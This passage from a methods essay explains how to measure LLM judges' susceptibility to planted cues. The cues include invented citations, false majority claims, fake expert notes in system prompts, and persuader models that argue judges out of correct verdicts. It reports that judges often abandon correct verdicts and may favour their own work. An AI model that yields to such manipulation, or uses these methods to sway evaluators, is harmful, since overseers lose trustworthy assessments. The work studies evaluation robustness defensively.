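The results are harder to interpret than a flip rate because the same coefficient changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. If β₁ is 0.5, the cue raises a 50% chance of picking R₁ to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. The margin for effects too small to matter also varies in this way. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention of about 0.18 on the log-odds scale, which is 4.5 percentage points when the judge picks R₁ 50% of the time and 1.5 when it picks R₁ 90% of the time. A tester who uses this margin and one who uses 5 percentage points could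 therefore disagree about whether a cue's effect on the same judge matters.

Dubois and colleagues fit their models with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each β. They argue that these methods represent uncertainty in small samples more accurately than the usual formulas. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how to apply the method but not how well it fits real judges. A model that leaves out an important influence, such as a cue having more effect in second place, can give a precise but misleading answer, so it is safest to report the simple rates as well.

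A dry run without a cue can reveal mistakes in whichever analysis the tester chooses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a cue test, the tester sends the original prompt a third time and analyses the verdicts as if that prompt had contained a cue. The excess should be close to zero. If dry runs on different sets of items give significant results much more than 5% of the time, there is a mistake in the script or the statistics, such as treating several prompts from one item as independent.

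## Telling cue-following from other changes, and harm from help

Subtracting chance flips gives an estimate of how many verdicts the cue changed, but doesn't show whether they moved toward the cued response or away from it. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse response, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each kept 84% of their verdicts. But GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the cited response 12 percentage points more often than it had without the citation, while GPT-4o picked it 13 points less often.

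### Net shift toward the cue

With only two possible verdicts, every flip goes either toward the target response or away from it. If N cued prompts produce T flips toward the target and A flips away from it, then

flip rate = (T + A) / N

net shift = (T − A) / N.

Chance raises the flip rate, but on average it adds nothing to the net shift. If a judge picks the target with probability p each time it receives a prompt, repeating the prompt moves its verdict toward the target with probability p(1 − p) and away from it with the same probability. The net shift therefore needs an uncertainty interval but no correction for chance.

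The rate of flips toward the target is half the sum of the flip rate and the net shift, and the rate of flips away from it is half their difference. The table gives both for some of the judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Its figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published ones.

| Judge | Cue, favouring or attached to the worse response | Flip rate | Net shift | Toward | Away |
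|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Invented citation | 16% | +12 | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Invented citation | 16% | −13 | 1.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Invented citation | 36% | −36 | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Claimed majority | 8% | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| Clef | Claimed majority | 27% | +27 | 27% | 0% |

GPT-4o changed 8% of its verdicts under the majority claim, but this is mostly chance, since it changed about 5% on a plain repeat. A net shift of zero, however, can also occur when a cue moves verdicts toward the cued answer on some items and away from it on others, so the tester should report T and A as well as their difference.

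### Harmful and helpful flips

The net shift needs no answer key, because it depends only on which response the cue favours. To find out whether a flip did damage, the tester also has to know the correct verdict. A *harmful flip* is a change from a correct to an incorrect verdict when the cue is added, and a *helpful flip* is the reverse. Either kind can go toward or away from the cue:

| | Cue favours the wrong response | Cue favours the correct response |
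|---|---|---|
| Flip toward the cue | Harmful | Helpful |
| Flip away from the cue | Helpful | Harmful |

The *harmful flip rate* is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of items the judge got right without the cue. The *helpful flip rate* is the number of helpful flips divided by the number of items it got wrong without the cue. The change in accuracy combines the two counts and equals (helpful flips − harmful flips) / N, where N is the total number of items.

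Suppose a tester gives a judge 400 pairs of responses, and the judge picks the correct response in 320 of them. The tester then adds a claim that most people prefer the wrong response. The (invented) results are:

| | Correct with cue | Wrong with cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without cue | 256 | 64 | 320 |
| Wrong without cue | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
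|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | (64 + 4) / 400 | 17% | How many verdicts differ once the cue is there? |
| Robustness rate | (256 + 76) / 400 | 83% | How many verdicts stay the same? |
| Net shift | (64 − 4) / 400 | 15 points | How far does the cue pull verdicts toward its target? |
| Harmful flip rate | 64 / 320 | 20% | How many correct verdicts are lost? |
| Helpful flip rate | 4 / 80 | 5% | How many wrong verdicts are put right? |
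| Accuracy | 320 / 400, then 260 / 400 | 80%, then 65% | How good are the verdicts overall, without and with the cue? |

The judge lost 15 points of accuracy, equal to the net shift. The two match only because the cue always pointed to the wrong response, so every flip toward that response was harmful and every flip away from it was helpful. If the cue points to the correct response on half of the items, a judge can follow it often without losing accuracy.

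Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to this in the main test by Brown and colleagues, where a fake expert note contradicted the judge's own verdict on every item, so the note was right only where the judge had been wrong. On about 980 items, the judge switched to the note's side 159 times. These switches made 78 correct verdicts wrong and 81 wrong verdicts correct, so accuracy only rose from 74.7% to 75.1%.

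Brown and colleagues also calculate accuracy as if only the misleading notes had been present, which lowers Sonnet's accuracy to 66.8%. They say this figure represents an attacker who knows which verdicts are correct, while the 75.1% represents an outdated or mistaken note that may point either way. The design fits the second description less well than they suggest, because a note that pointed at random would contradict the judge only about half the time and so would have fewer chances to change a verdict. Readers can't interpret "accuracy with the cue" unless the tester states which items received which cue.

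### Verdicts that already agree with the cue

In the audit of 400 pairs, the judge picked the wrong response 80 times before the cue was added. The cue favored that response, so none of those 80 verdicts could flip toward it. They still count in the denominator of the flip rate and the net shift, which can make a poor judge look robust.

A weaker judge than this one might get only 200 of the 400 pairs right. If both judges follow the cue on 20% of the pairs where it contradicts their original choice, the better judge makes 64 flips toward the cue, or 16% of all pairs, and the weaker one makes 40, or 10%. The weaker judge appears less biased because it had already chosen the wrong answer, which the cue favors, on more of the pairs.

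To avoid this, the tester can divide the number of flips toward the cue by the number of items where the judge had not already picked the target. Both judges then score 20%. Alternatively, the tester can write two cued prompts for each item, one favouring each response. One of them contradicts the judge's original verdict, so half of the cued prompts can produce a flip toward the cue, however accurate the judge is.

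### Harm that appears without a cue

The harmful flip rate has a different problem because it covers only items that the judge got right the first time, sometimes by luck. A second verdict on the same items will be less accurate on average, even if the prompt stays the same. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

In the extreme case, a judge has an 80% chance of being right on every item, independently each time. It gets about 320 of 400 pairs right. When the tester sends the same prompts again, the judge gets about 64 of those 320 wrong. That is a harmful flip rate of 20%, the same as in the audit, although no cue was added. The judge also corrects about 64 of its 80 wrong verdicts, so its accuracy stays at 80%. Someone who saw only the harmful flip rate would wrongly conclude that repeating a question damages a fifth of the judge's correct verdicts.

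The remedy is to calculate the same conditional rates on an uncued repeat. The tester uses the first sending to decide which items the judge got right, then compares the cued verdicts and the repeated verdicts on those items. Suppose the judge in the audit changes 16 verdicts each way on the repeat:

| | Uncued repeat | Cued prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that became wrong | 16 of 320 (5%) | 64 of 320 (20%) | +48 |
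| Wrong verdicts that became correct | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | −12 |
| Flip rate | 8% | 17% | +9 points |
| Accuracy on this sending | 80% | 65% | −15 points |

The cue accounts for 15 points of the harmful flip rate, and chance for the other 5. The cue also kept 12 wrong verdicts from being corrected by chance. These 12 don't appear as flips, but they are part of the cue's effect. Adding them to the 48 extra harmful flips gives a net shift of 60 verdicts, or 15% of 400. The excess flip rate is only 9 points because it subtracts the 12 missing flips when it should add them.

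Running each prompt several times reduces the number of harmful flips that happen by chance but does not eliminate them. Brown and colleagues took the majority of three runs, both with and without the cue. For the judge that is right 80% of the time on every item, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, so its harmful flip rate would still be 10.4% when the prompts are repeated without the cue.

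Some papers report the share of flips that are harmful, which depends heavily on how accurate the judge was to begin with. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to compare 100 pairs of responses, then sent a follow-up message arguing for the response that the judge had rejected. Of the flips that they could check against human preferences, 64% were harmful. But the judges gave up 54% of their wrong verdicts and only 45% of their correct ones. Most flips were harmful because 68% of the original verdicts were correct:

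(0.68 × 0.45) / (0.68 × 0.45 + 0.32 × 0.54) ≈ 0.64.

A judge that abandoned correct and wrong verdicts at the same rate would have ended at 68% accuracy. The judges did slightly better than that, but their revisions still lowered accuracy. Chance played almost no part, since only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when the original prompt was repeated.

### Swapping two labels

Some measures compare two opposite cues directly, without an uncued prompt. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached a different label to each response and then exchanged the labels. Their *verdict shift rate* for labels X and Y is

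P(judge picks the first response | first is X, second is Y) − P(judge picks the first response | first is Y, second is X).

GPT-4o picked the first response in 62% of pairs when that response was labelled as written by a human expert and the other as coming from an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it picked the first response in 44%. The verdict shift rate is therefore +18 points in favour of the expert label. A general preference for the first position largely cancels out because it raises both percentages.

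Marioriyad and colleagues describe this measure as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels trade places, but they calculate the difference between the two percentages. With 100 pairs, choices of 62 and 44 could result from 18 flips, all toward the expert label, or from 94 flips, with 56 toward that label and 38 away from it. The published figure works like a net shift, and calculating the flip rate would require the individual verdicts.

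### Pushing in both directions from a baseline

Adding an uncued prompt lets researchers measure each cue's effect separately. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models from five families each dilemma in three versions: no cue, a cue for option A, and the matching cue for option B. The same design can be used to test judges, but the paper's percentages don't apply to them because the models were choosing between options, not grading responses.

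For an option d, the shift is

Δ(d) = (share choosing d with a cue for d) − (share choosing d without a cue).

A positive shift means the model followed the cue. Blandfort and colleagues say a cue *backfires* when it makes the model choose the cue's target less often. They also compare the two directions, using log-odds so that shares near 0 or 100% do not distort the comparison. The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A), where s(A) and s(B) are the changes in the log-odds of choosing A and B, each under its own cue.

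Suppose a judge picks each response half the time without a cue. A cue for B raises B's share to 70%, but the matching cue for A raises A's only to 55%. The shifts are 20 and 5 points, or about 0.85 and 0.20 in log-odds, so the asymmetry is about 0.65. A tester who wrote cues for only one response would report a small effect if it was A and a large one if it was B.

The audits covered three sets of questions:

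| Task | Average shift | Drift when the uncued prompts were run again | Significant effects that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which of two groups of people to save from death | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas, conflicts between everyday values | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

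On the first two tasks, models showed no clear preference in some comparisons without a cue, but about 40% of those comparisons had a significant asymmetry once the cues were added.

Backfire was concentrated in particular models and cues. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, 73% of the significant effects on BBQ went against the cue, while DeepSeek had almost none. Vague evidence ("I think I heard somewhere…") and survey results backfired most often, and worked examples least often. In some models' written reasoning, backfires often came with remarks about fairness or discrimination, as if the model were correcting for improper influence. That explanation may not apply to a judge comparing two answers about decimals, where no social group is involved.

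In the dilemmas about saving lives, 26% of significant effects were backfires when the cue opposed a model's existing preference, compared with 13% when the cue agreed with it. This pattern is worth checking for in judges. A judge that becomes firmer when contradicted looks robust if the tester compares only single verdicts, but repeated runs or probabilities would reveal the change.

### The Evaluation Robustness Score

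Dutta and Moharir combine a flip rate and a directional measure in a single number, the Evaluation Robustness Score (ERS). It applies to messages sent after the judge has given a verdict, and it has two ingredients:

- **Persuasion susceptibility (PS)** is the share of verdicts that change after a message in favour of one response.
- **Directional steering (DS)** is how much more often the judge picks the target after that message than after a neutral request to reconsider. If the difference is negative, DS counts as zero.

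The score is

ERS = 1 − (α × PS + β × DS),

where the weights α and β add up to 1. Dutta and Moharir set both to 0.5.

In one version of the test, the message always backed the response the judge had rejected, and 49% of verdicts changed. Every flip necessarily landed on the target, so PS and DS are both about 0.49 and the score is 0.51. In the other version, they chose the target without regard to the first verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts changed, with a directional difference of −0.018. DS then counts as zero, and the score rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.194 = 0.903.

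A flip rate of 19.4% with a net shift of −1.8 points means that about 9% of all verdicts moved toward the target and 11% moved away from it, assuming that the neutral request changed nothing. The judges changed their verdicts about as often when the message supported those verdicts as when it opposed them. Because the messages often changed verdicts but did not reliably move them toward the target, Dutta and Moharir call the effect reversibility rather than control.

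The results of the two runs are hard to reconcile, however. About half of the messages in the balanced run also opposed the first verdict. If these had been as effective as in the other run, they alone would have changed about 24% of all verdicts, more than the 19.4% that changed in total. Something besides the choice of target, perhaps the wording, probably differed between the runs, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.903 can't be attributed to balancing the targets alone.

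The score also has a narrower range than its formula suggests. Take a test in which the message backs each response equally often and a neutral request changes nothing:

| Judge's behaviour | PS | DS | ERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes a verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks the response that the message backs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the other response | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Reverses every verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

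With equal weights, even a judge that always obeys the message scores 0.5, the same as one that reverses every verdict. A judge that always defies the message scores better than one that always obeys it, although the message determines every verdict in both cases. Reporting PS and the signed directional difference separately avoids these ambiguities.

### Changes in scores

A judge that gives scores can move without changing its overall assessment, so the tester has to decide what counts as a change. The *mean score shift* is the average of (score with the cue − score without it). It keeps the direction and includes small movements, but increases and decreases cancel out. A threshold rule counts only large changes, such as the two places on a five-point scale that *Jagged Judges* requires. The invented results below, each for 100 responses, show how far the two can diverge:

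| What the cue does | Mean score shift | Changes of two places or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers 60 scores by one point | −0.6 | 0% |
| Lowers 10 scores by three points | −0.3 | 10% |
| Raises 10 scores by two points and lowers 10 by two | 0 | 20% |

In the first row, the cue has a substantial and consistent effect that the threshold rule does not detect. In the last row, one in five scores changes, but the mean does not show it. If the scores will be used as training rewards, the mean shift matters most. If the developer accepts every response scored 4 or 5, the tester should count the scores that move into or out of that range, even by a single point.

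Thresholds are hard to compare between studies. On scales from 1 to 100, Brown and colleagues count a change as a flip if it is at least 10 points from the average of the item's uncued scores. That is about a tenth of the range, whereas two places on a five-point scale are half of it. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an agent 100 for completeness on a text-editing task it had completed correctly. With a false expert note added, the judge confirmed that every stated requirement was met but gave it 88, objecting that two of the agent's three macros did nothing meaningful. This is a flip under the 10-point rule, but an equivalent change on a five-point scale would be about half a place and would not count under the two-place rule.

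The problems with flip rates apply to scores too. A response that already has the top score of 5 cannot gain from a favourable cue. If the tester selects responses because their first scores were high, those scores will tend to fall when the responses are scored again, even without a cue. Repeating the scoring without a cue shows how large that fall is and how many scores cross the threshold by chance.

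### Changes in probability

When a judge returns probabilities, the tester can measure movements too small to flip a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues define the *probability shift* as the average change in the probability of the target response:

Δp = average of (p with the cue − p on the original prompt).

On Lukassen and colleagues' maths and science questions, the typed decision models nearly always picked the better response, usually by a wide margin, so a moderate shift in probability rarely changed the verdict. When the researchers padded the better response, Perplexity Decider picked it only 1 point less often, but the average probability it gave that response fell by 0.06. For Jev, the drops were 9 points and 0.16.

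The noise floor for these shifts is the average amount, ignoring direction, that a probability moves when the original prompt is sent again. It was 0.003 for the median model but about 0.10 for Solar Decide. The majority claim raised Solar Decide's probability for the target by 0.06, which is below its noise floor and so seems indistinguishable from noise.

That comparison is too strict, because the noise floor describes single probabilities, while Δp is an average in which increases and decreases cancel. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so an average distance of 0.10 implies a standard deviation of at most √0.10 ≈ 0.32 for the repeat differences. Over 439 items, this random movement would give the average a standard error of at most 0.32 / √439 ≈ 0.015. A shift of 0.06 is four times as large, so the majority claim probably did affect Solar Decide, even though its verdicts alone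 left the result unclear. The tester can check this directly by calculating the signed average for the uncued repeat, which should be close to zero, and putting an interval around the difference between the two averages.

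## Comparing judges and reading published flip rates

Lukassen and colleagues found that a claimed majority changed about 1 in 100 of GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts beyond chance. Brown and colleagues found that a false expert note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts. The cues, tasks and calculations all differed, so these figures don't show that GPT-6.1 Sol is the more robust judge.

### CALM's tests on newer judges

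Lukassen and colleagues sent every judge the same 13,251 cued prompts and two copies of each original, so their results are well suited to comparing judges. Two of their seven text-writing judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also tested in CALM in 2024. The other five date from 2026. The table shows the excess flip rate, in verdicts per 100, for invented citations and claimed majorities.

| Judge | Citation on the worse response | Citation on the better response | Majority for the worse response |
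|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 13 | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12 | 29 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 26 | 3 |
| Eight typed decision models, median (range) | 15 (8–18) | 26 (8–38) | 15.5 (3–27) |

The 2026 judges react far more strongly than the older ones to a citation added to the better response. They may be better at detecting that the citations are fake, so the stronger reaction doesn't necessarily make them worse judges.

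Majority claims changed 15 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3 for GPT-4o, and 1 to 6 for the 2026 judges. The two older judges are too few to represent a generation, but the excess of 13 to 31 for CALM's six judges from 2024 suggests that judges have improved.

However, CALM's figure for GPT-4o was 13, compared with 3 in the rerun. The 95% intervals, roughly 6 to 20 for CALM and 1 to 5 for the rerun, don't overlap, so the choice of items alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Lukassen and colleagues used the same sentence and the same preference data, but they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0, used all 439 questions where CALM used 150, and shuffled the order of the responses. They also always named the worse response as the majority's favourite, while CALM doesn't specify which one it named. Any of these changes could have contributed, so two studies can differ by 10 points even when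 they use the same judge and cue.

### Challenges after the verdict

*Jagged Judges*, the Meta study from August 2026, tested what happens when someone disputes a verdict. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI performed 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a response was unsafe, whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. Seven tasks offered two possible verdicts, and the other seven used the same material with a five-point scale and the two-place threshold.

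The researchers first measured how much the verdicts changed without a challenge. They repeated the prompt, added a random string with a note to ignore it, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these three tests, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. The researchers then challenged each verdict, either once or in ten successive messages. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the original after being challenged, averaged over the judges.

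| Challenge | Two verdicts, after 1 message | Two verdicts, after 10 | Five-point scale, after 1 message | Five-point scale, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| False consensus of three reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |

None of these messages simply repeats the request for a verdict, so the mildest challenge is the closest available control. With two possible verdicts, a single appeal to an expert changed the verdict 7.5 percentage points more often than mild doubt did. After ten messages, the difference had disappeared on both scales. Much of the expert claim's effect may therefore come from questioning the verdict at all. The false consensus, however, still changed considerably more verdicts than mild doubt did.

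The study's headline figures are higher. Fixed challenges changed 25 to 71% of verdicts, and challenges that another language model wrote to suit each conversation changed 62 to 91%. The first range matches the results for false consensus, the most effective fixed challenge, after ten messages on tasks with two verdicts. It reflects variation between tasks, not between judges. For the second range, three models each served as the persuader, and an item counted as changed if any of them succeeded. The rates by turn are lower, at 54.5% for two verdicts and 44.5% for the five-point scale after ten messages, probably because they average over the three persuaders.

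Five of the six datasets had known answers. On those five, 56 to 63% of the changes under fixed challenges moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% of the changes under the adaptive persuader. Only 3 of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge had significantly more changes toward the correct answer than away from it. Accepting such challenges will usually make a judge less accurate.

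The researchers conclude that judges' tendency to agree with the user outweighs accurate reassessment. But the original verdicts may have been mostly correct, as they were in the test by Dutta and Moharir. In that case, most changes would be harmful even if the judges were just as likely to abandon a wrong verdict as a correct one.

### A false expert note for judges with tools

Brown and colleagues tested whether judges that can check the facts resist a false claim about them. Four judges decided whether an AI agent had completed its task. Depending on the dataset, they could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts. The cue was a note in the system prompt claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion from the judge's uncued verdict. Each verdict was the majority of three runs.

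The table shows the harmful flip rates. The last two rows follow from the published counts and rates.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File management | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal use | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software bugs | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All items pooled | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |
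| Average of the five datasets | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

Brown and colleagues summarise the result as "up to 40%" of correct verdicts changing, which matches the average of Opus 4.7's five rates. The highest individual rate, 77%, comes from only 47 correct verdicts, 36 of which changed.

The ranking also depends on how the results are averaged. Giving each dataset equal weight makes Qwen3-235B look almost as easily swayed as Opus 4.7. Pooling all the items gives it a lower flip rate than GPT-OSS-120B, because more than half of its correct verdicts came from the software dataset, where its verdicts rarely flipped. The equal-weight average suits a developer who wants a rough idea of how a judge handles different kinds of task. For one particular task, the closest dataset alone is a better guide.

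Brown and colleagues suggest that the note may have less effect when the judge can settle the question by running a test. The software dataset, which includes such tests, had a lower pooled rate (22%) than file management (33%). But the rate was 21% for web research, where the judge had no test to run. The researchers didn't measure how easy each task was to verify, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

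The direction of the note mattered more consistently. Software was the only dataset where claims of success overturned more correct verdicts than claims of failure:

| Task | Correct passes overturned by a claim of failure | Correct fails overturned by a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| File management | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal use | 28% | 5% |
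| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

The software dataset is so large that it hides this pattern in the pooled results for individual judges. Qwen3-235B, for example, seems slightly more responsive to claims of success (28%) than to claims of failure (23%). Without the software items, the figures are 24% and 55%.

An overall rate therefore depends on how much of the agents' work was good. With the rates for web research, a dataset where 80% of the correct verdicts were passes would have a harmful flip rate of

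0.80 × 53% + 0.20 × 14% ≈ 45%.

If only 20% of the correct verdicts were passes, the rate would be about 22%, even though the judges would be just as susceptible. The observed rate of 21% suggests that most of the correct verdicts in that dataset were fails. Reporting the two directions separately avoids this problem.

### Which of these figures can be compared

The table below adds the original CALM results by Ye and colleagues, given as ranges from the lowest to the highest judge. The *Jagged Judges* figures are averages over nine judges after a single challenge.

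| Study and cue | Place and turn | Items | Denominator | Allowance for chance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: claimed majority | After the responses, before the verdict | 150 preference questions | All verdicts | None in the rate; repeat rate published separately | 21–39% |
| Lukassen and colleagues: claimed majority, 2026 text-writing judges | After the responses, before the verdict | 439 preference questions | All cued prompts | Changes on a repeat subtracted | 1–6% |
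| Lukassen and colleagues: invented citation, 2026 text-writing judges | Inside a response, before the verdict | 150 preference questions | All cued prompts | Changes on a repeat subtracted | 9–32% (worse response), 26–35% (better response) |
| *Jagged Judges*: expert authority | New message after the verdict | Mostly borderline cases | All verdicts | None in the rate; uncued changes published separately | 21.5% (two verdicts), 6.2% (five-point scale) |
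| *Jagged Judges*: false consensus | New message after the verdict | Mostly borderline cases | All verdicts | None in the rate; uncued changes published separately | 32.3% (two verdicts), 22.0% (five-point scale) |
| Brown and colleagues: false expert note | System prompt, before the verdict | About 980 pieces of agent work | Verdicts correct without the cue | Majority of three runs; nothing subtracted | 11–38% |

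The two rows from *Jagged Judges* form a fair comparison of cues because everything else stayed the same. The two majority rows from CALM and its rerun come close to a fair comparison of judges once the reader subtracts CALM's repeat rate, though GPT-4o's drop from 13 to 3 shows how much the remaining differences can affect the results. No similar adjustment would make the expert note from Brown and colleagues comparable with the expert challenge in *Jagged Judges*, because the note came before the judge had started and the challenge came after the judge had given a verdict.

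#### One set of verdicts, several rates

The choice of measure can change the size of the result and the ranking of the judges, even when the verdicts are the same. The table below uses the majority test by Lukassen and colleagues. The harmful flip rates are approximate because they were calculated from rounded figures.

| Judge | Excess flip rate | Flip rate | Harmful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
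| Clef | 27% | 27% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| Solar Decide | 3% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 8% | 6% |

Clef moved 27 verdicts in 100 toward the worse response. It had originally been right on about 75, so it lost 27 / 75 = 36% of its correct verdicts. That is close to the 38% for Opus 4.7 under the false expert note. Clef's excess flip rate of 27% makes the two results look further apart.

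Solar Decide has a lower excess than Claude Sonnet 5.5 but a higher flip rate, because it has many chance flips. Chance flips also affect comparisons between groups of judges. By the robustness rate, the median typed decision model looks more robust than the median text-writing judge from 2026 in eight of the eleven tests where the verdict should stay the same, but in only three after correcting for chance.

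Some of the harmful flips that Brown and colleagues counted happened by chance. Their weak cue, the reviewer's hedged remark, gives a rough upper limit on how many. Unless that remark made the judges less likely to flip by chance, chance accounts for at most 11 of the 31 points in the expert note's average harmful flip rate across judges and datasets.

#### How hard the items were

*Jagged Judges* mostly used items on which the researchers expected judges to be uncertain. They chose them to make the differences between challenges visible, which is reasonable, but it raises the rates. For one safety dataset with two possible verdicts, they also ran the test on a random sample:

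| Challenge | Difficult items | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% |
| Expert authority | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| False consensus | 29.0% | 16.3% |
| Adaptive persuader | 69.7% | 70.3% |

The selection nearly doubled the rate for false consensus but barely changed it for the adaptive persuader, so a correction based on one kind of challenge would be wrong for another.

Agreement among a panel of judges is a fairly easy way to describe an item's difficulty. The researchers counted how many of the nine judges agreed on each item before any challenge. The larger the majority, the fewer judges later changed their verdicts, with a typical rank correlation of about −0.6. The size of the majority predicted changes better than whether judges repeated their own verdicts. Verdicts also changed more often on items that had split the human annotators. With two possible verdicts, false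 consensus changed 37.0% of verdicts on those items, compared with 26.6% on items where the annotators had been unanimous.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models and the 2026 text-writing judges were vulnerable on largely the same prompts. In their statistical model, the two groups' prompt effects had a correlation of 0.95. Two studies that use different items can therefore report different rates even for identical judges. If both published separate rates for items with high and low panel agreement, readers could at least compare items of similar difficulty.

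#### What the judge had to decide

The flip rates in *Jagged Judges* also varied with the task. After ten messages falsely claiming a consensus, the judges had changed 25% of their binary verdicts about toxicity and 71% of those about whether an AI had written a text. Judges can infer authorship only from style, so they may have had little basis for keeping their first answers.

The ranking of the judges also changed. Averaged over all six kinds of challenge, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its two-way verdicts on whether political answers were evasive, more than any other judge. On AI authorship it kept 43%, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 83%. The kinds of challenge that worked best on a given judge were usually similar across datasets, but the overall rates differed. A test on one task can therefore suggest which cues to worry about on another, but not how many verdicts they will change.

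Lukassen and colleagues found that, for the typed decision models, the type of cue explained 25% of the variation in how far a cue moved the probabilities, while the choice of model explained 1.4%. An average over mixed cues therefore depends heavily on which cues the researchers included and differs little between models.

### Whether more capable judges are less biased

Some results suggest that stronger judges are harder to sway. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, swapping the responses changed fewer verdicts for the more accurate judges. In the CALM rerun, it changed fewer verdicts for the 2026 text-writing judges than for the two older ones.

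Brown and colleagues conclude that a judge's susceptibility to cues doesn't track its capability. Opus 4.7 was their most accurate judge without a cue, at 76.3%, just ahead of Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers counted only the misleading notes, Opus 4.7 fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges, and Sonnet 4.6 became the most accurate. When they also counted the notes that happened to be right, Opus 4.7 still lost 14 points, while Sonnet 4.6 had no net change.

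This is a convincing counterexample to the idea that the most accurate judge is the safest. But it is weak evidence about how accuracy and safety are related in general, because the four judges' accuracies without a cue were within six points of each other. Yang and colleagues compared judges ranging from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to much stronger ones, so a relationship with accuracy was easier to detect.

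Sonnet 4.6's good result includes the terminal and software datasets, where the same model had produced the agents' work. Brown and colleagues suspect that it may have favoured its own work there. On the other three datasets, its pooled harmful flip rate was 21%, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 22% and about half of Opus 4.7's 40%.

In *Jagged Judges*, Sonnet 4.6 was one of the most easily swayed judges. Averaged over all tasks and challenges, it kept 51% of its verdicts, the same as the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were not consistently firmer either. GPT-5 kept 42%, GPT-5.2 kept 70% and GPT-5.4 kept 59%. Sonnet 4.6 may resist a note in the system prompt but change its verdict when someone argues with it, or its tools may have helped it in the other study. The two designs differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

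The type of cue probably explains part of the disagreement between studies. The order of two responses never indicates their quality, so a better judge has a clear reason to ignore it. An expert's opinion looks like evidence, and a judge that considers the whole prompt may give it more weight. A stronger judge may even change more verdicts when citations are invented, because it detects that they are fake. Lukassen and colleagues report that, averaged over all twelve tests, GPT-4o changed 8.7 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and the median 2026 text-writing judge changed 9.7. That average includes the fake citations and the emotional rewrites, so it can't show whether newer judges are worse at ignoring irrelevant information.

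#### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning at length before answering might make a model less dependent on cues. In *Jagged Judges*, the three judges with reasoning on kept 79 to 81% of their verdicts, while the other six kept between 42 and 70%. But the reasoning judges all came from Google and xAI, and the study tested no OpenAI or Anthropic model with reasoning on.

The closest comparison is between two versions of Grok 4.1. When challenged, the reasoning version kept 81% of its verdicts and the other version kept 65%. The reasoning version kept more on 12 of the 14 tasks, all except the two on AI authorship. But when the researchers repeated the same prompt, it changed 11.7% of its verdicts, compared with 3.1% for the other version. Its resistance to challenges therefore can't come from a general tendency to repeat itself. One pair of models isn't enough to show that reasoning protects judges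 in general.

The relationship between checking and resistance to the note varied among the judges that Brown and colleagues tested. When Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 took more steps before deciding, the note overturned slightly more of their correct verdicts (correlations of about 0.2), while the two open models had fewer overturned. The researchers didn't control the number of steps, so the correlation doesn't show that checking does harm. A judge may take longer on an unclear case, which would also be easier to overturn.

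#### Similar accuracy, different bias

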